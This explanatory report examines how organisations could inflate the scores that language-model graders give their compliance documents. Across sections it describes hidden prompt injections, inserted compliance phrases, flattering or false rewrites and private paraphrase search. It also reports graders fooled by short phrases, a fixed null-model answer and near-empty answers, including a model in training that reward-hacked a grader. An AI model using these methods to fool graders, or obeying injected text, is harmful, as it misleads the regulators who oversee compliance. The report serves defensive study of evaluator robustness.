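# How audited organisations can game language models that grade their compliance documents

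## How a language model grades a document, and what its author controls

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It can also act as a grader, which reads a document and returns a score or verdict based on stated criteria. Researchers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The written criteria and the scale together make up the rubric.

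Researchers, auditors and companies have begun to try graders on compliance documents, which are texts that an organisation submits or publishes to show that it meets a rule or standard. Examples include technical documentation under the European Union's AI Act and model cards, in which AI developers publicly report what a model can do, how they tested it and where it falls short. Assessing such documents by hand is slow and expensive, which explains much of the interest. But the audited organisation gains from a high score, and as the author it controls every word of the document.

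### One grading run

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives both the full prompt and a worked example for graders of AI documentation, so it illustrates well how a grading run works. The grader scores excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, each against a single article of the EU AI Act. One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a fictional system that predicts road hazards, and is scored against Article 10, on data governance.

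Software first converts the file into a form the model can process. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes sending each page of a PDF to the model as both an image and extracted text. A simpler set-up may send only the text. In both cases, the author makes the file and can include text that the software extracts but a person looking at the page doesn't see.

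Next, the software joins that text to the rubric in a single prompt. Marino and colleagues begin their prompt with the format for the answer and a scale from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). They then instruct the model to judge strictly by the cited article and to ignore any self-assessment in the documentation. After that they give an outline of the AI system, the text of the article and the excerpt itself, and they end by calling for scores that are rigorous but fair. Headings separate these parts, but to the model the headings are just more text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompts with well-built database queries, which keep commands apart from data so that the database never executes what a stranger types into a form. Language models enforce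 no such boundary inside a prompt, because they only predict the next piece of text from everything before it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this.

The model then writes its answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the SafeRoute excerpt a 3. According to the excerpt, outlying districts have about 35% of the road network but supplied under 12% of the incident reports in the training data, and predicted risks there were 17% lower on average. Gemini's explanation was positive about the developer's documentation of the bias and negative about how much of it the developer had left in place. Three people with legal training read the same excerpt and gave it 2, 3 and 3.

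Marino and colleagues ask the model for the score before the explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a template that asks for the reasoning first. The order matters because a model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot have influenced the score, unless the model also reasoned in hidden text before answering, as many newer models do.

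Last, a threshold turns the score into a decision. Marino and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as compliant and 1 to 3 as non-compliant, so SafeRoute fails by one point. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, instead gives each document a probability of compliance between 0 and 1 and flags any below the threshold for escalation. The documents are cryptoasset promotions, which British financial rules require to be fair and clear. With any threshold, a small change in wording matters a great deal to a document whose score is near it and hardly at all to others.

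A document's author has some influence over every step of the grading. The audited company chooses the file format and what the file contains. The document's text goes into the prompt, and in a real assessment the company would presumably supply the outline of the system too. The grader draws its reasons, for and against, from the document's wording. Without the 12% figure, for example, Gemini would have had less evidence against SafeRoute. An author who knows the threshold also knows what score is enough. Marino and colleagues let their human experts consult outside sources, while the models had only the material in the prompt. If a company leaves out an awkward fact about its system, a grader limited to the prompt cannot find it elsewhere.

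### Absolute and pairwise scoring

SafeRoute's 3 is an absolute score, a mark given to one document on a fixed scale. In pairwise scoring, the grader reads two documents and decides which is better, and whoever runs the exercise can then rank all the documents by their share of wins. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, cover both methods with one formula, R = P(X, C) (subscripts omitted). X is the set of documents, C is the context (instructions, rubric, any worked examples), P is the model's evaluation and R is the result. R is an absolute score when X contains one document and a pairwise verdict when it contains two. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the wording of the prompt, the order of the documents and the randomness in how a model picks its words can all change R.

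Each company has to meet the legal standard regardless of how other companies do, so absolute scoring is the natural choice for compliance. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on marking students' mathematics, also treats absolute scoring as the method for grading against a rubric. Pairwise scoring suits league tables, such as a ranking of companies by how much they disclose.

The choice between pairwise and absolute scoring affects how easily an author can sway the result. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had four open models judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise scoring and 9% under absolute scoring. In another test, where both answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the absolute scores tied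 in 85 to 93% of cases, but the same models declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons. When a grader picks a winner between equally good answers, it has only style left to judge them on. The study used chatbot answers and fairly old models, so the exact figures may not carry over to long compliance documents, though the mechanism seems general. Absolute scoring also has a weakness, because different graders use the scale differently and one grader's 4 may be another's 3.

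### Four routes to a higher score

An audited organisation can try to score higher than its conduct merits in four ways, ranging from text that human readers never see to text in plain view.

The least visible method is a hidden prompt injection. A prompt injection is text in a document that the grader treats as an instruction rather than as material to judge. It is hidden when software can read it but a person looking at the page can't see it. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text instructing the recruiter's scoring system to approve the CV. The text is unrelated to the applicant's merits, and anyone who finds it will struggle to think of an innocent explanation.

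Phrase insertion adds wording that scores well on the rubric but leaves the substance non-compliant. The added wording is visible to any reader. Sarkar added such phrases to promotions that broke the rules in substance, and calls the result "compliance theatre", meaning that the right phrases are present but the practice has not changed.

Flattering but true rewriting keeps to the facts and changes how they come across. This includes leaving things out, as long as everything left in is true. Good measurements of its effect come from scientific peer review, where researchers have tested AI reviewers on many versions of the same paper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changing one aspect of the presentation at a time. Five AI reviewers then scored the versions.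 Playing up the comparisons a paper already reported raised its overall score by 0.29 points on average, and by as much as 0.93 with some combinations of rewriter and reviewer. Playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Fancier vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a cruder method, a single automated rewrite, raised the scores of 60 papers from the same conference by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

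A false statement of fact is the most visible method of all, but it arouses the least suspicion because it looks like any other sentence. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that models drafting compliance documents resisted open commands to override their instructions fairly well, but handled false information poorly. The paper suggests this is because an override command looks out of place, whereas a correction to a figure is an ordinary part of the work. The same explanation probably applies to models that grade compliance documents.

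The routes overlap. Sarkar inserted short statements of fact, so a company that used such phrases untruthfully would also be making false statements. In the peer-review rewrites from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, most edits were stylistic, but the more substantive ones were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments did not support. An author who starts by polishing a document can end up fabricating claims, perhaps without noticing.

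### Gaming and honest clarification

Gaming means raising the score without improving the conduct it should measure, so that the score moves further from what the conduct merits. Clarifying a document can also raise the score without changing the conduct, but it makes the score more accurate. For example, if a company reviews its system's logs every month but forgot to mention it, its score is too low, and adding that sentence brings the score closer to what the company's conduct merits.

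A grader cannot apply that test from the document alone, because the sentence about monthly reviews reads the same whether or not the reviews happen. Even the company might be unsure in intermediate cases, such as when one engineer opens the logs most months and the document calls this a monitoring process.

A redraft that scores higher may be clearer, may present the work more flatteringly, or may have scored higher by chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clarity legitimately matters in a review, since a muddled account of a method is a real fault in a paper. They also found that low initial AI scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall. Chance alone would produce some of that pattern, because a paper that got an unluckily low score the first time will usually do better the second time.

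Some rules require documentation, so writing it is part of complying. The AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a company that truthfully writes a missing section has complied to that extent.

### What the author knows

How much an author can influence a score depends on what the author knows about the grader. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats a grader as a measuring instrument made up of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the threshold. An author might find out any of these.

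The rubric is often the easiest part of the prompt to get, since laws and many standards are public and an author can write to them heading by heading. This is a legitimate practice, and one of the legal experts who read the SafeRoute excerpt said it was easier to assess because its headings followed the legislation closely. The rest of the prompt is harder to get, and its wording can change the score. When Marino and colleagues replaced their "rigorous but fair" line with one that called for harshness, the average score from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Li and colleagues found that the choice of AI reviewer changed the size of a rewrite's effect and sometimes its direction, so an author who tunes a document to the wrong model may gain nothing or even lower its score.

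An author who can score drafts in private needs to know much less, because they can write many versions and keep the one that scores best without knowing why it did better. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes such a search over rewordings of a paper's abstract that preserve its meaning. The search needed no access to the model's inner workings, and it raised scores consistently across several conferences and models. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) puts one such search at over two thousand model calls per paper. A couple of rounds with feedback may achieve little. In tests by Li and colleagues, a rewriter that had the reviewer's comments did not consistently beat one that rewrote the paper a second time without them, and the gains shrank after the second pass.

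A regulator can keep its prompt secret and refuse to score drafts. But if its grader runs on a commercial model, an author can buy access to the same model and build a rough copy of the grader.

### When presentation is cheaper than substance

A toy model shows the incentive. All its figures are invented. Let

score = substance + presentation

where substance counts the rubric items that a company really meets, and presentation counts the items that the grader credits on wording alone. The rubric has ten items and the pass mark is seven. The company's document earns five, all for real practices, so the company needs two more points. Adopting a missing practice costs EUR 200,000. Writing a paragraph that sounds like the practice costs EUR 500.

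| Practices adopted | Paragraphs written | Score | Cost (EUR, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 400,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 200,500 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 1,000 |

All points count equally, so a company that considers only cost buys two paragraphs and saves EUR 399,000. It has no reason to combine paragraphs with the more expensive option.

Suppose each paragraph has only a 50% chance of convincing the grader, independently of the others. The company lacks five practices, so it can write five paragraphs for EUR 2,500, and the chance that at least two succeed is about 81%. With private scoring, it can redraft the failures before it submits anything, which improves the odds further. EUR 500 per paragraph is, if anything, a high estimate. Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on model calls for about 4,200 versions of whole papers, or roughly $7 per version, including about ten AI reviews of each.

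Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In the toy model, a company with seven real practices scores seven, and so does a company with five real practices and two paragraphs that have no practice behind them. The score can no longer be used to tell the two companies apart. Spending can't be used either, because a company that has seven practices but described only five would pay the same EUR 1,000 to add two truthful paragraphs.

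Real companies also weigh other things. Some practices pay for themselves, employees may refuse to write what they know is false, and the chance of an inspection adds an expected penalty to the cost of a false paragraph. At these prices, such considerations would have to be worth more than EUR 199,500 per paragraph to make the real practice cheaper than the false paragraph.

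## Language models that already grade AI documentation

In the toy model, the grader always credits a real practice that the document describes. Actual graders make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them, and an author who wants a higher score can exploit those mistakes. Several studies have compared language models' scores with human scores on AI documentation and similar texts.

### Why people want graders, and who uses them

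Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing a high-risk AI system by hand takes up to two and a half days' work and costs up to EUR 7,500. They also cite an estimate of up to 17% of an AI project's total cost. These estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so they are guesses about a procedure that nobody had yet carried out. Such costs would be hardest on small companies.

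Most publicly described graders are research projects. Companies and hobbyists also offer tools, but few of these grade documents. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 online tools that help companies work out how the Act applies to them, and examined 12 closely. Six of the 12 come from companies, two from non-profits, two from academics, one from a hobbyist and one from the European Commission. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. With most of the 12, users answer questions about an AI system and get a list of the duties that apply to it. Only two use AI, and the Commission's tool, a branching questionnaire, is not one of them.

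One of those two, a custom version of ChatGPT, does accept documents, but it was unreliable. It wrongly classed a system as prohibited when running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly classed the same system as high-risk on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but the tool may also change a correct answer when a user wrongly objects. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's input was complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues list as a threat that users may frame their input to get a better answer, but they did not test this.

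Developers also share tools that grade documentation. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One item there is an AI agent that reviews model cards for completeness and for compliance with the AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. It is unclear how many people rely on it.

As far as public sources show, no regulator yet uses a language model to score AI developers' documentation. The closest thing to official use is an experiment by Japan's AI Safety Institute, which compared policy documents and did not judge companies. Use inside companies is harder to rule out, because a compliance department has no reason to announce that it has a model review its drafts.

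### Agreement with legal experts

AIReg-Bench, the source of the SafeRoute example, is the most direct test of graders on AI documentation. Companies almost never publish their technical documentation under the AI Act, so Marino and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts. The model first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. For each system, it then drafted plans, each specifying whether and how the system would breach one of five articles of the Act, and wrote an excerpt to fit each plan. The articles cover risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

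Six people with legal training did the human scoring, three to each excerpt. They also rated the excerpts' realism, with a median of 4 out of 5. They agreed only moderately on compliance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Much of the disagreement came from two people, one of whom scored about 0.9 points low on average and the other 0.6 points high. One expert gave an excerpt about credit scoring a 1, while the other two each gave it a 5.

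The researchers compared each model with the median of the three experts, mainly by weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between model and experts) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A model that always matches the experts gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. Because the formula squares the gaps between the model's scores and the experts', one miss by three points counts as much as nine misses by one point. In the table, "average lean" is positive when a model gives higher scores than the experts on average, and "average miss" is the average size of the gap in either direction.

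| Model | Weighted kappa | Average lean | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 0.625 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 0.692 |
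| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. For comparison, a grader that gave every excerpt a 3 would miss the individual experts' scores by about 1.3 points on average. So the better models picked up much of what the experts saw in the text.

OpenAI's o3 mini was the most lenient model. It scored higher than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and lower on 1.7%, even though its prompt included instructions to ignore self-assessments and be rigorous. With a pass mark of 4, a grader like this will pass many documents that the experts would score at 3. A company that assesses itself can also try several models and report the most lenient one's score, without changing its documentation.

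Marino and colleagues' harsh prompt brought GPT-4o's average score closer to the experts' average. However, its kappa fell, its ranking of the excerpts moved further from the experts' ranking, and its average error grew. The prompt presumably lowered scores that had been right as well as those that had been too high.

The excerpts behind these results disclose more than a company that wanted to pass would. GPT-4.1 mini wrote most of them to a plan that called for a breach, and the experts could look for that breach only in the excerpt and the system outline. The kappa of 0.863 therefore measures how well a model reads a document that contains evidence of its faults. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could game such graders by manipulating their documentation, but they did not test this.

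All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published results on this benchmark for newer ones. Models have improved a lot since, so today's best would probably do at least as well. They may not have much room to do better, though, because the three experts disagreed so often that their median depends partly on chance.

### Other comparisons with human judgement

A grader of real compliance work would see many files, some of them irrelevant. Bhaladhare's master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), tested something closer to this. Its audit agent asks a company about 30 controls, such as supplier checks and human oversight, and scores each from 0 to 5 based on the answers and files it receives. The agent assessed three invented companies of low, medium and high maturity, giving 90 scores. Of these, 73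 were within half a point of the average of two human assessors, 8 were too high and 9 were too low. The two assessors agreed exactly with each other on 65 of the 90.

A company might be able to exploit some of those errors. At the weakest company, the evidence for privacy protection and for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) was a claim with no supporting document. Both humans gave a 3 on each control, but the agent gave a 1. At the middling company, Bhaladhare deliberately submitted the wrong kind of document for the privacy control. The agent gave it a 3 because it contained some privacy-related material, while both humans gave it a 2. If the agent behaves like this generally, a company would score higher by attaching a file, even one of the wrong kind, than by only stating what it does. Two controls are weak evidence for a general rule, but a company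 with private access to the agent could quickly test whether it holds.

The agent also marked down three Word files because the software had failed to decode them, and it could give the three controls at most 2. After Bhaladhare fixed the software, a manual review scored them 3, 3 and 4. An honest company can lose points this way without learning why.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also used a language model to study real safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude traced 710 commitments from one version of a framework to the next. It recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped each commitment, and whether the developer's own announcement mentioned the change. Zhu then rechecked 244 of the 710 entries, including all those affected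 by later changes to the coding rules, and corrected the agent's record of what had happened to the commitment in only 4 of them.

The entries on announcements needed 56 corrections, but 46 of them moved a change from "silent" to "partially announced", a category that Zhu added only after the agent's first pass. The larger weakness is that only Zhu checked the agent's work. Three further runs by the same model agreed closely with one another, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Zhu's agent also had an easier task than a grader, since spotting that a "must" has become a "may" takes less judgement than deciding whether a safeguard is good enough.

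Agreement between models and human graders was far worse in the Japanese experiment. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five open models compare AI safety policy documents in pairs. Each model scored the similarity of the two documents from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics, such as data quality or international cooperation. Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs, which compared the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with a 2023 White House order on AI and with the US government's 2025 action plan. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average.

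A grader that misses by that much is close to useless. Based on the researchers' published scores, a grader that always answered 2, without reading anything, would have missed by about 1.1 points. The choice of model also made more difference than the choice of human. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using the method to produce drafts for a person to check.

The task was to judge similarity, so the result does not carry over directly to compliance. Semitsu and colleagues blame the poor result on their prompt, which named the six levels ("partial overlap", "limited overlap" and so on) without a detailed rubric or worked examples. On AIReg-Bench, where graders did well, Marino and colleagues gave their models the text of the law, and Bhaladhare defined each level by the kind of evidence it needed. Semitsu and colleagues also used mostly smaller models than the best ones on AIReg-Bench, so the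 rubric may not fully explain the gap.

### Scoring completeness for six cents

A simpler kind of grader measures only how much a system's documentation discloses, not whether the system complies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes one that grades model cards and other public documents. Its rubric divides 100 points among eight sections: safety evaluation (25), critical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (20), model details (15), training data (15), intended use (10), inputs and outputs (6), hardware and energy use (5), and risk mitigations (4). The sections are divided into narrower topics. One of these, worth 4 points, is how the developer tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

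For each topic, the software searches the web for what the developer has published. Three language models then label the material "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Grading 50 AI models this way cost less than $3, or under six cents each. This is not directly comparable with the EUR 7,500 figure, which covers a legal assessment of a whole system rather than a count of disclosed topics. At this price, a regulator could grade every model on the market each week, and a developer could grade every draft of its documentation.

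The results look plausible. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points on deceptive behaviour by models, missing 148 of the 200 points available across all 50 models (4 per model).

Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking these scores against human ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a human-led ranking from the same month, gave xAI a very different score of 14 out of 100. Its rubric has much more on training data, computing power and how people use the models, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that either score is wrong. Wan, Klyman and colleagues used AI agents to help search for information on some companies, but they reviewed by hand every item the agents found, and the whole project took a year.

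A completeness score can rise a long way when a section is present but says little. The score works like this:

score = sum over all topics of (weight × credit)

A grade of "detailed" earns a credit of 1 and "absent" earns 0. Mamirov and colleagues give no figure for "mentioned", so this example assumes it earns half. An invented model card covers six of the eight sections in full but leaves out critical risks and safety evaluation, which contain 14 topics worth 45 points. The developer then adds one vague sentence on each of those topics, such as "we take cyber risk seriously and consider it before release".

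| Version of the model card | Six other sections | Two risk sections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on risks | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 14 vague sentences | 55 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Full account of all 14 topics | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Fourteen sentences close half of the gap between silence and full disclosure, and they take the developer from below the typical provider to nearly the level of the best. Even if "mentioned" earned only a quarter of the credit, the score would still rise to about 66. Two vague sentences, one on cyber risk and one on biological and similar weapons, together earn 5 points, as many as a full account of the developer's hardware, software and energy use. Mamirov and colleagues gave the risk topics heavy weights because those topics matter most, but this also means that a vague sentence about risk earns more than one about any other topic.

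Mamirov and colleagues discuss the danger that developers will write for the score, but think their design resists it. They point out that superficial statements score lower than specific ones. This is true, but superficial statements can still get the score for "mentioned", and a developer willing to invent specifics could get the rest. They also expect the vote among three models to make gaming harder. A vote helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when all three overrate the same sort of sentence. Finally, they argue that inflated documentation will stand out when compared with other developers' documentation, or over time. That might work if somebody makes the comparison and the other developers haven't inflated their documentation too.

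Vague text is also common when developers aren't trying to game a grader. Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that about 65 mentioned safety evaluation, often only in passing. An empty sentence that a developer adds to raise a score will look much like one that another developer wrote in haste.

### Verdicts that stay the same without the rule

A grader that agrees with experts may be applying the rule in its prompt, or it may be relying on a general idea of good and bad conduct that it picked up in training. Either method would produce high agreement as long as the rule and the general idea lead to the same verdicts.

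Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, found a simple way to tell the two apart. They gave models a rule and a short description of a case, and asked for a one-word verdict, compliant or non-compliant. Then they asked again with the same case but a changed rule. They either deleted the rule, swapped it for one from an unrelated field, or negated it, so that "must" became "must not". For example, a company that encrypts its customers' data should go from compliant to non-compliant when a rule requiring encryption is changed to forbid it.

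The nearly 4,000 cases came from 20 fields, including data protection, finance, the AI Act and the rules of platforms such as Reddit. Four of the five models were general-purpose, and the fifth was Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to filter harmful content.

| Rule in the prompt | Verdicts that changed (all five models) | Match with the original correct verdict (four general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
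| Original | – | 90.3–91.9% |
| Deleted | 5.3% | 87.5–91.6% |
| Negated | 7.0% | 79.5–89.7% |
| Swapped | 8.2% | 83.2–89.6% |

Deleting the rule changed about one verdict in nineteen and barely reduced accuracy. Two of the models were slightly more accurate without it. Llama Guard 3, however, called almost everything compliant whatever the rule was, and got about half the verdicts right. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to using the model for a task it was not built for.

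An innocent explanation is that most of the cases were easy. Anyone can guess that a hospital which sells patient records without consent has broken a rule, and a grader that guesses right without the rule may still use it in harder cases. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed 73 to 78% of the verdicts on them, compared with 8 to 12% over all cases. Llama Guard 3 had 49 such cases, and swapping the rule changed its verdict on all of them. So the models do react to the rule when its presence decides their answer.

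The control is weaker than those percentages suggest. It selects cases where a model has already changed its verdict once, so more changes are expected. Sadhu and colleagues also calculated how often the verdicts would have differed if the new ones had been unrelated to the old ones, which was 67 to 72% of the time for the general-purpose models. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly changed its verdicts more often than this calculation predicted for it. Negating the rule should reverse the verdict in such cases, but it changed only 33 to 52% of verdicts, though this part of the test used only a few dozen cases per model.

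Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to graders of compliance documents. All five models came out in 2024 and are small or mid-sized, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), so they are far behind the models that a regulator or company would use now. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which is about two sentences. If the important clause came later, it was already missing from the prompt, so deleting the part that was included could hardly make a difference. The cases were short accounts of what somebody had done, whereas a compliance document is a company's own description of itself.

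The size of the effect also depends on the material. Sadhu and colleagues ran the largest general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 70B, on a set of contract questions whose answers depend closely on exact wording. Changes to the rule altered 32% of its verdicts there, compared with 8% on the main set.

They also had the model quote the relevant clause before giving its verdict, a fix that many designers of graders would try. On the cases where the verdict had stayed the same through every change to the rule, this did not significantly improve any model's results, and it lowered one model's accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

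The results suggest that a company could game a grader without knowing its rubric. If the grader's verdict depends mostly on a general concept of compliance, a company can write to that concept, and can learn roughly what it is from any widely available model. Keeping the rubric secret would then protect a regulator less than one might expect. Companies would gain the most where a rule requires something unusual, because a document that describes ordinary good practice could pass without meeting the requirement.

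None of this proves that a document's author can game the grader, because Sadhu and colleagues changed the rules and never the documents. A grader that misses changes to the rule could still respond sensibly to the facts of the case, and a company would then have to misstate those facts to get a better verdict. A direct test would keep the rule and the conduct fixed and change only the wording, as Sarkar did by inserting compliance phrases into financial promotions.

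## Short phrases and empty answers that earned high scores

Researchers first ran such tests, which change the wording but keep the substance fixed, on news summaries and chat replies. These texts are short and already had human ratings, so it was easy to see when a grader's score did not match a text's quality.

### Four added words

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text. They used 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. Their graders were FlanT5-xl, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, all long obsolete. They found the phrases using only FlanT5-xl, the smallest grader, and a fifth of the articles and conversations, then tested them on the rest.

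Adding four words to the end of a text raised the average score FlanT5-xl gave for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 on summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 on replies. The words didn't form a sentence, and a human reader would probably have taken them for a mistake. A summary with the phrase almost always ranked first among the 16 summaries.

Pairwise scoring was much harder to game. The best four-word phrase for overall quality raised a text's average chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 51.3% on summaries and 53.9% on replies. Raina and colleagues suggest that an absolute score is easier to inflate because the phrase only has to raise one number, whereas in a comparison it has to work against whatever text the grader sees beside it.

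They also ran every comparison twice, with the order of the texts swapped, and averaged the results:

chance that X wins = ½ × (chance that X wins when shown first + chance that X wins when shown second)

Suppose, for illustration, that a phrase makes the grader choose the first text 80% of the time, whichever text contains the phrase. A text containing the phrase then wins 80% of comparisons when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. These average to 50%, so the phrase gives the text no overall advantage.

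Raina and colleagues tested this plausible explanation and found little support for it. When they kept the altered text in one position and searched for new phrases, those phrases worked only slightly better, if at all. Most of the protection must come from something else, perhaps the comparison itself. Lower accuracy also doesn't fully explain why FlanT5-xl's absolute scores were easier to raise. They matched human ratings less well than its comparisons did on summaries, but about equally well on replies, where the absolute scores still rose far more.

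Raina and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Tripathi and colleagues, whose rewrites of chatbot answers swayed pairwise verdicts more than absolute scores. But those rewrites made the answers sound better, while Raina and colleagues added near-gibberish. Pairwise comparison may protect against strings that exploit a quirk in how a model uses a scale, but do little against a more appealing style. That weakness would matter wherever graders compare disclosures in pairs, as researchers have tried with climate reports.

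### A fixed text at the top of the leaderboards

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text to every question without reading it, and ran it through three public chatbot benchmarks. A version of GPT-4 graded all three. The figures for AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks, are corrected for answer length.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
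|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Pairwise | 86.5% wins | 57.5% wins |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Pairwise | 83.0% wins | 82.6% wins |
| MT-Bench | Absolute, 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error, but a tie is bad enough for a program that ignores the question.

Zheng and colleagues first tried texts that simply praised themselves or asked for a high mark, and these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. They succeeded with a prompt injection that imitated the layout of the grading prompt, so the grader treated part of the answer as part of its instructions. Pairwise scoring didn't help because the grader no longer correctly identified which texts it should compare.

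### Weaknesses that have shrunk

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler failure by accident. They were training a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5 72B as the grader, when the model stopped solving them and wrote only a stock opening line, of the kind that comes before a worked solution. The grader marked this as correct, even though it had the right answer in its prompt and only had to check whether the response matched it.

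Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a dozen graders and five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted these answers. The last column shows how well each grader agreed with humans on ordinary answers.

| Grader | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case (one answer, one question set) | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
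|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with humans nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. So a high kappa on honest documents, such as those in AIReg-Bench, is weak evidence of how a grader will handle manipulated ones.

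On average, the commercial models accepted far fewer near-empty answers than the large open ones, and retraining on examples of empty openings almost removed the problem. But a low average can hide a high rate on some kinds of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty answers to general questions and 28.2% of those to competition mathematics, so an auditor who had tested it only on general questions would have thought it safe. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports the same failure in another laboratory's training run, where 200 of the 216 wrong answers that the grader approved were completely blank.

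Some forms of reasoning before the verdict help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen3 models were more accurate and more consistent in tests of bias when they used their built-in reasoning. Merely prompting an older model to reason is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues did this and took the majority of five verdicts, the average for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the average for the 7B version rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

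### Weaknesses that persist

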